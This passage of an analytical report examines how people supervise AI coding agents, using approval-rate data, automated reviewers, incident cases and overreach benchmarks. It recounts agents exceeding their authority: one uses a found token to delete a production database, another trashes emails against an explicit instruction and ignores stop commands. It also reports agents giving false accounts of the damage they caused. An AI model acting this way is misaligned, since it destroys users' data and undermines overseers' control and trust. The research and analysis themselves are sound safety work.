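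A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts propose a wrong action and users refuse 30 prompts, for an approval rate of 97 percent. Those 30 refusals could include all 10 wrong actions or none of them, so users could be catching anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the wrong actions.

Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It checks actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a confined area with limited access to files and the network. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 reached the reviewer and it approved 713, or 99 percent. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that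 the reviewer at Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, blocks around 4 percent of the actions it checks. These reviewers make mistakes, and they see different actions from those Claude Code users see. Still, their figures suggest that someone who read every prompt closely would also approve most of the actions.

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than commands. That may well be true, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If users objected to any single decision 3 percent of the time, they would reject 39 percent of plans that contained 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users can also reject a plan just to ask for a different approach before the agent has done any work.

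The figure at least shows that the same people who approve almost every command will say no when they have a reason to. In the shared folder, the user can disagree with the criterion in a plan to "delete everything unopened since 2023, except contracts", but would have to work that criterion out from a series of delete commands.

### Standing rules and sessions without prompts

A standing rule lets an agent run a type of command without asking again. According to Anthropic, 5 percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow any script in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a script can do nearly anything a shell command can, including delete files. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points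 every five weeks.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, gathered independent evidence on these rules by collecting 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these files, 22.2 percent let the agent use "rm", which permanently deletes files, on anything it chose, and 14.5 percent let it run any Python script. Only 1.1 percent had a rule forbidding any action.

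Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, or would never do so. Judging by the settings files, a good number of programmers appear to allow it permanently. The survey and the files cover different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone acted against their stated preference. Programmers also don't normally publish these files. Those who do may be less cautious than average, and some of their projects may have held nothing worth protecting.

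The tool may also have suggested the broad rule. According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to add a rule after repeated approvals, and that rule can cover a command with any target. Someone who has approved deleting three temporary files could accept a rule that also covers deleting the signed contract.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that started a second agent with its checks switched off. The researchers attribute these rules to the friction of constant approvals, which they say also leads people to turn off the sandbox or approve commands they don't understand.

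These habits affect how to read the 97 percent, which covers only the prompts that people still see. Once users have exempted routine commands, the remaining prompts should be less routine, and attentive users should refuse more of them. Running a session without prompts isn't necessarily reckless. Some of the 25 percent may have run in an isolated environment where a bad deletion would do little damage, and Anthropic doesn't count those separately.

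### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they use it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Interruptions also rose with experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users now supervise by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

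Closer watching is a reasonable explanation for the additional interruptions, but they could rise even if people paid less attention than before. Users who have switched off prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Users also interrupt agents mostly for mundane reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32 percent of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

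Part of the rise in automatic approval with experience may also be because heavy users were different from the start, rather than because anyone's behaviour changed. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who gave up after a week appear only at the beginner's end of the curve.

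*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides a partial check from outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69 percent of the sessions came from Claude Code, whose users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed stable over time, even as programmers let agents write more of their code. The study did not sort users by experience, so it neither confirms nor refutes the rise that Anthropic found.

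Users objected after a turn far more often than they interrupted the agent. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46 percent of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent had written practically all the code as when they had shared the work. Yet the code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users can evidently object often to an agent's work and still miss serious problems in it.

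### Earned trust or fading attention

As the practitioners' answers suggested, people may approve more actions and write broader rules over time because they have learned that the agent is reliable, which would justify checking less. They may instead have stopped reviewing what they approve, in which case they would approve a bad action as readily as a good one.

Evidence that people's trust in the agent is earned comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent fails less, people should intervene less. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well. The company also treats both fewer interventions among staff and more interruptions among experienced customers as signs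 of healthy supervision. The two measures are different, but it is hard to say what result would have counted against that view.

Yu and colleagues found some evidence of inattention among code reviewers. Approval rose with the number of agent submissions a reviewer had already handled, and the date added little. If reviewers had approved more because updates had improved the agents, approval should have risen with the date. However, the two effects are hard to separate for people with a median of 17 reviews each, since everyone gains experience as the months pass.

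Yu and colleagues also looked at people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Approval rose by similar amounts for three of the agents: 9.8 percentage points for GitHub Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. This fits a general habit of approving better than trust based on each agent's record, which would probably have grown at different rates. However, the comparison covers only 75 pairs of reviewer and agent, and approval fell for a fourth agent, which had ten pairs.

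A third possibility is that reviewers were overloaded. The median response time of the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog. People who supervise agents face similar pressure. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10 percent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Cursor says that people inspect approvals less carefully when they have to switch between several agents' prompts.

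Companies that make agents could collect better data to distinguish trust from inattention:

- Refusals by level of risk. A user with well-founded trust would approve more routine edits over the months but still refuse dangerous deletions. An inattentive user would refuse less of both.
- Time spent on each prompt. Attentive users should take longer over an unfamiliar or destructive command than over one they have seen fifty times.
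- Regret. If people are right to approve more, the share of approved actions that they later undo or complain about should stay low.
- Reactions to change. When a new agent arrives or the work moves to an unfamiliar folder, earned trust should drop until the agent has proved itself again. A clicking habit would carry over.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests also tracking how acceptance rates shift as a user tires. An attentive user's approvals should depend on what the agent proposes and hardly at all on the time of day. All of these measures would be more informative if the company also planted errors, because it would then know which approvals were mistakes.

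### How often an action is irreversible

In the February study, Anthropic also estimated how many agent actions are risky. It sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models, rather than from Claude Code. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

If 0.8 percent of an agent's calls were irreversible, as in the sample, a harness that asked only about those calls would show one prompt for every 125 calls, which would be far less tiring than asking about nearly everything. The harness would have to recognize those calls reliably, though, and even the 0.8 percent figure rests on Claude's own judgement from each call's context. Some of the actions may have been simulations. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, such as repeated file edits, so irreversible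 actions probably look rarer than they would if each task counted once.

Humans also supervised agents less on complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions with several coding agents, including some from the SWE-chat collection. They used a language model to find the points where a programmer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5 percent of the 16,118 episodes they found, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. In another 8.44 percent the damage was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes (0.07 percent) it was hard to reverse. In most of the 11, the agent had crossed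 an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the programmer had not yet saved to it.

Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, or roughly one a year at five sessions a day. The true rate could well be higher, since the method finds only damage that someone noticed and mentioned to the agent. It misses cases where a programmer discovers a missing file a month later or restores it without telling the agent.

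The low rate also depends on people paying attention. Among problems whose outcome was logged, the agent fixed 91 percent after the programmer objected and only 3 percent without prompting. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as agents work for longer without anyone watching.

### Manual and automated review in flagged sessions

Anthropic tried to compare the harm under each form of review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for harm, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10.

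Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it according to the risk. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's article about its customers, describes an engineer at the technology company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when his work touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause severe harm, and they will look worse even if people and the automated reviewer are equally good at catching mistakes. The bias could also favor manual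 sessions, because agents in auto mode work longer without a pause and have more time to do damage.

Grading only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and exactly 10 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 percent for manual approval and 2.4 percent for auto mode. The whole gap would come from the systems flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

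The model's grades add further uncertainty. When Tang and colleagues had a model rate the severity of damage in their own sessions, its ratings matched the experts' final rating 64 percent of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Random grading errors would tend to make a real difference between the modes harder to detect, but grading damage more leniently in one mode could create a false difference.

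It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions a person had approved. In manual mode, a broad standing rule lets a command run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside. Some of the 6.3 percent may therefore reflect missing prompts rather than careless approvals. That would still favour auto mode as people use it, but it would be weak evidence of how well they review the prompts they see.

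The result is in the same direction as that of the experiment on testers, which didn't have most of these problems, but the size of the gap is much less certain. To measure it properly, Anthropic could randomly assign new accounts to one mode or the other and grade a random sample of all their sessions.

### Records from other companies and other work

Published records from other companies mostly describe what automated reviewers do. Gomes and McPeak report that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats under Cursor's reviewer, and Vorwerck reports that about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions include a blocked action. Neither these accounts nor OpenAI's give the share of prompts that people approve, so there is no figure from a rival product to compare with the 93 and 97 percent.

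The data also come overwhelmingly from programming. But Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Their study covers how much work people delegate and what kind, but not how they answer approval prompts.

Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare an agent's work before releasing it. A programmer who approves a bad edit can usually restore the old version, but someone who asks an agent to clear out a shared folder may have only a recycle bin, or no way to recover the files. A 97 percent approval rate would therefore be more worrying for deletions like these, even if people read the prompts just as carefully.

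## Reports of agents deleting the wrong things

Incident reports describe actions that someone knows were mistakes, while usage records usually don't identify which actions were mistakes. The reports can show in detail how an agent came to delete the wrong files, but not how often this happens, because hardly anyone posts about a deletion that went well.

### An analysis of 290 public reports

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Iowa State University and Microsoft collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing a file system. GitHub, where users report faults to a product's developers, supplied 205 of them. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive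 action.

Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it did damage. The researchers developed their categories by hand on 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 39 percent involved deletion, 44 percent involved writing to files, and 17 percent involved leaked secrets such as passwords. Many of the writes replaced a file's contents, which can destroy the file as thoroughly as deleting it. A harness that asks for confirmation only before deletions would miss these cases. In 42 percent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

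Users usually couldn't rely on the agent to tell them about the damage. In reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases, apologized in 21 percent, and gave a false account in 11 percent. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where this is known, 83 percent of users noticed the harm immediately and 10 percent noticed it later. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people who never notice a missing file don't report it.

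In 40 percent of the reports with a known outcome, users could not fully recover from the loss (23 percent lost everything affected and 17 percent lost part of it). Recovery was easy in 31 percent and took considerable effort in the remaining 29 percent. These figures cover overwritten files and leaked secrets as well as deletions.

The 40 percent is also likely to be too high as an estimate for all such mistakes, since people have more reason to post about a lost dissertation than about a file they restored in ten seconds. The session logs examined by Tang and colleagues contained about 1,360 episodes of damage that was easy to reverse and only 11 of damage that was hard to reverse, or less than 1 percent. That share is probably too low, because the logs miss losses discovered later.

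### Overlapping causes

The researchers looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's review. Many reports had more than one.

| Source of the failure | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instruction not followed (56), hostile instructions in something the agent read (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguard that failed (147), fixed policy that didn't suit the task (130) |
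| User's review | 105 | Action approved automatically (80), uninformative prompt (31) |

Some of the model's wrong actions came from misunderstanding the goal, as when an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. In other cases, the agent did more than the user asked. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

In 27 reports, the model used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because that character is shorthand for the home folder. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs, describes a similar command that listed three project folders for deletion and ended in "~/". Someone skimming an approval prompt would see three harmless names and might miss the last two characters.

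Newer models have made such mistakes too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a home folder for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another case, in which the developer was testing protection against this kind of accident.

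Many harness failures arose because a restriction blocked one way of doing something but not others. In 77 reports, the limits on the agent's built-in tools did not apply to shell commands. Blocking the standard delete command isn't enough either, because a short Python script can delete the same files.

Strict limits also caused trouble. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. A permission that expired after that one task would have prevented this.

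The higher count for harnesses doesn't establish that they are more to blame than models. The cause counts include the 83 flaws that had done no demonstrated harm, many of which were probably harness faults. Also, users go to GitHub to complain about a product's faults, so the sample overrepresents those faults.

The figure for automatic approval is just as hard to interpret. Automatic approval appears in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 percent, which would suggest extra danger only if fewer than 28 percent of ordinary sessions ran without prompts. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code is close to that, at 25 percent, but it covers one product and a different period. Some posters may also not have mentioned their settings. The comparison therefore can't show whether switching prompts off makes a bad deletion more likely.

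The problem is easier to see in the 31 reports with uninformative prompts. In the researchers' example, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a dense script with an error check, the edit and a search, and includes an option to turn off future prompts for the command that edits files in place. A user who chooses that option to get past one confusing prompt will see fewer prompts about later edits.

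### Why the reports give no failure rate

The collection includes 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 37 about Cursor. These numbers depend on how many people use each product and how readily they post about problems, so they don't show that Claude Code is the most dangerous of the three.

The total also doesn't show how common these accidents are. At the rate in Tang and colleagues' logs, a million sessions would produce about 530 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage, more than all the reports collected over two years. Coding agents have millions of users, so most serious mistakes are probably never reported publicly. To measure a rate, researchers also have to count the tasks that went well, as they do in controlled tests of overreach.

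Individual cases are more useful for working out which safeguards failed. Three accidents from 2026 are relatively well described. A fourth was widely blamed on an AI agent but may not have involved one.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. This is called compaction. If the shorter version omits an instruction, the model no longer receives it. The researchers found this problem in 28 of the 290 reports, and in 38 they found that the model ignored an instruction it had received. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it couldn't follow one that the harness had dropped.

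Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, blamed compaction for an accident with her email in February 2026. She had been testing OpenClaw, the agent that the Virginia Tech students used, on a small "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots of what happened next. The agent began running commands to move mail to the trash, including everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director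 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent removed hundreds of emails.

Yue had authorized the agent to read and suggest, but had explicitly withheld permission to delete. The agent began deleting without asking her. Her instruction existed only in the conversation, and the harness did not enforce it. If the harness had required her approval for every deletion, the model could have lost the instruction without harming the inbox.

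She says the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction. That is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had worked well on the test inbox for weeks, which fits her explanation but doesn't confirm it.

Compaction alone doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. The harness may have held new messages until the current run finished. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command. It apparently works only when "stop" is sent on its own, and each of her messages contained other words. A stop command that requires exact wording is of little use to someone who is panicking.

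Yue may have been able to recover the emails, because the commands moved them to the trash, where they can normally be restored for a while. She didn't say in her posts whether she got them back, so the word "deleted" in the headlines may exaggerate the loss.

According to Fortune (2026), Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to go from the toy inbox to her whole inbox. Her test was reasonable, but if the failure occurred only because the real inbox was so large, as she believes, the test could not have revealed it. Similarly, an agent that works well on 50 files from a shared folder may still forget its instructions after reading 50,000.

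### A database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes.

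Crane describes the following steps:

1. The agent ran into a problem with mismatched login credentials.
2. It searched for another way to gain access and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task.
3. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.
4. Railway deleted the storage volume that held the live data. Crane says it took nine seconds.

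PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and nobody approved the command. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it. Deletions made through Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours.

Crane believed the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The latest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and his customers, the rental companies, had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether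 it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of disaster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface and to deletions of backups.

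So undo existed, but Crane could neither see it nor use it himself. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but it still lost a weekend's work, and its customers had to serve people without their bookings. The earlier calculation for the shared folder assumed that a successful recovery would cost 20 dollars, which does not account for losses like these.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but that its design made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both companies had reason to protect themselves, and Crane had already contacted lawyers. Their accounts are most reliable where they agree: nobody told the agent to delete anything, the token allowed far more than the job required, and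 the interface had no undo.

Crane also asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation from the conversation whether or not it matches what produced the command.

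One of the rules the agent quoted does not clearly apply to what it did. The rule prohibited destructive git commands, which change a project's version history, unless the user explicitly requested them, but the agent had sent a deletion request to a hosting company. A written rule can fail because the model ignores it or because nobody anticipated the action, and we can't tell from the agent's apology which of these happened at PocketOS.

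### A test copy linked to the originals

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechRadar, he was building software to analyse historical stock options data and had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

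The first ten of eleven tasks went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the files. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the developer's working files. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, it treated these links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted the originals. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the mistake to a clean-up script the agent had written.

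The agent deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it should have deleted. It then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The warning was useful, but the agent had been deleting roughly 470 working files a second, too fast for anyone to notice and step in before most of the damage was done.

The agent was authorized to clean up the test copy but explicitly not to change the originals. It appears to have made an honest mistake about what the clean-up would affect, so a clearer instruction probably would not have helped. It is unclear whether the developer approved the clean-up. Even a careful reviewer might have approved deleting the test copy, since the request itself was sensible. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to see where the links led.

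The developer couldn't undo the deletion with Git, his version control system, because the agent had also deleted Git's stored copies of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, so an agent that can delete the project can often delete the history too. A backup on a disconnected drive would have survived.

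The evidence for this case comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Several outlets repeated the story, but their reports aren't independent evidence. The mechanism is believable, because clean-up scripts are known to go wrong by following a link out of a folder, but the exact figures come only from the developer.

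### A television series and a disputed cause

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server holding the edit, and that hundreds of days of work were lost. The same day, Örn (2026) reported in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but did not know of any AI involvement.

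As the story spread, people blamed the agent. In *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) gave TV4's explanation of human error beneath the headline, but then wrote that an AI agent had deleted the season.

Priestley (2026) reported on October 19, in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, that TV4 had concluded after an investigation that a person deleted the series by mistake, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but the premiere moved from November 22 to 2027.

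TV4's finding is better supported because it comes from a named executive and an investigation. Outsiders still can't fully settle the matter, since Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous and TV4 was investigating a loss that affected its own programme. A list of agent accidents compiled from the first week's headlines would have included this one, and some of the 290 public reports could contain similar errors about the cause.

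The failed backup mattered regardless of who deleted the edit. If TV4 is right, keeping AI agents off the server would not have saved the series, but a recently tested backup probably would have.

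## Tests of whether agents stay within what the user asked

Incident reports can't show how often agents go beyond what the user asked, so researchers give agents a fixed list of tasks in a simulated environment and record every action. In tests published in 2026, agents overreached in 0.2 to 46 percent of runs, depending on the agent, the harness and the tasks.

### A contract for each task

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 everyday and professional tasks. Each task has an "authorization contract" that consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. The agent sees only the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum, but not to post there. An agent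 that posts the user's code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix has completed the task but gone beyond what the user authorized.

Zhang and colleagues based 44 of the tasks on documented cases and made the other 242 by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The pressure might come from a vague instruction, an expired instruction left in the agent's memory, or an unauthorized shortcut. The agent could always complete the task without overreaching, but nothing stopped it from taking the unauthorized actions. It could also ask a simulated user questions, which the user answered without ever volunteering where the boundary was.

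One study tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2 percent of the runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Agents overreached about as often when they completed the task (19.1 percent of runs) as when they didn't (19.7 percent), so a finished task doesn't mean that the agent kept to its limits. More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort, but its effect differed by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent.

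Agents also weren't clearly more careful when more was at stake. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overreaching would do direct harm, agents overreached 17.9 percent of the time when it would and 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who hands over a shared folder can't assume that the agent will take more care with a signed contract than with an old installer.

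The mistakes also tended to repeat. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and 24.3 percent of the task-configuration pairs produced at least one overreach. The figure would have been about 47 percent if each run had independently had a 19.2 percent chance of overreach. Overreach therefore seems to be concentrated in particular pairs, and running the same request again is a poor safeguard.

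The true rate on these tasks may be higher, because the scoring covers only the unauthorized actions listed in each contract.

### Why asking the user goes with less overreach

Agents asked the user a question before completing the task in 31.8 percent of runs. They overreached in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject area.

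The agents chose when to ask, so a link between asking and less overreach doesn't show that asking prevents it. They may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easy to see and they would have respected it anyway. Adjusting for subject area doesn't rule this out, because tasks in the same area can still differ in how easy the boundary is to see.

The timing of the questions is another reason for doubt. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs that included a question, the agent asked its first question only after its first overreach, too late for the answer to prevent it. In the other 99, the agent asked something beforehand and overreached anyway.

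An experiment could settle this by requiring the agent to ask a question in a random half of the runs. The benefit of asking might still be smaller with real people. The simulated user had instructions to refuse every unauthorized proposal, whereas the people in Yan's study who had to approve every action let about 40 percent of the overreach through.

### Harmless requests and needless deletions

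*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harmless requests to coding agents. In its main example, a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and ".env.old", which holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the login details too.

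The full test has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent would commit fewer violations in it than a scripted overeager one. Every scenario can therefore distinguish careful agents from careless ones, but the test excludes the many ordinary requests in which there is little to get wrong.

The table gives the share of runs with overreach for the three models that they ran in all four harnesses.

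| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 percent | 11.8 percent | 12.8 percent |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 percent | 10.0 percent | 13.1 percent |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 percent | 6.6 percent | 13.5 percent |
| OpenHands | 1.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 4.5 percent |

Sonnet 4.6 overreached about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed 74.8 percent of the tasks, more than any other harness, so its low rates don't come from doing less, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. The researchers tested the products with their permission checks disabled, so Claude Code's 27.7 percent overreach rate doesn't describe its behavior with approval prompts or an automated reviewer switched on.

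The rates may also be somewhat too high. A person re-labelled 50 of the runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring rules had flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Sonnet 4.6. In the full set, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. A statement of consent helps, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task.

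### When the request leaves the target open

Users often don't name the thing they want changed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents that manage code projects, servers and other shared systems handle such requests. The study took 69 tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and worded each request in 32 ways, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about its target, and two levels of possible damage. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording.

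Five combinations of harness and model worked through all 2,208 requests without approval prompts and overreached in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of runs. Ji and colleagues put more emphasis on a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 percent, which excludes runs in which the agent changed nothing.

How precisely the request named the target made the biggest difference. Among runs in which the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 percent of the time when the request identified the target exactly, but only 8.6 percent of the time with the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". The share in which it acted on a wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 percent. Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread through a shared system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

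When a request is vague, several objects fit the description but only one counts as correct, so even a sensible guess will often be scored as wrong. The agent could have asked the user instead, and how often it did depended partly on the harness. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex and 10.5 percent in OpenCode.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The 128 tasks included cleaning up branches and stored files. Depending on the product, the agents proposed an out-of-scope action for 0 to 3 percent of requests that named the target and 31 to 75 percent of the broadest requests. In 384 runs with an added statement of whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system, no agent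 proposed an out-of-scope action.

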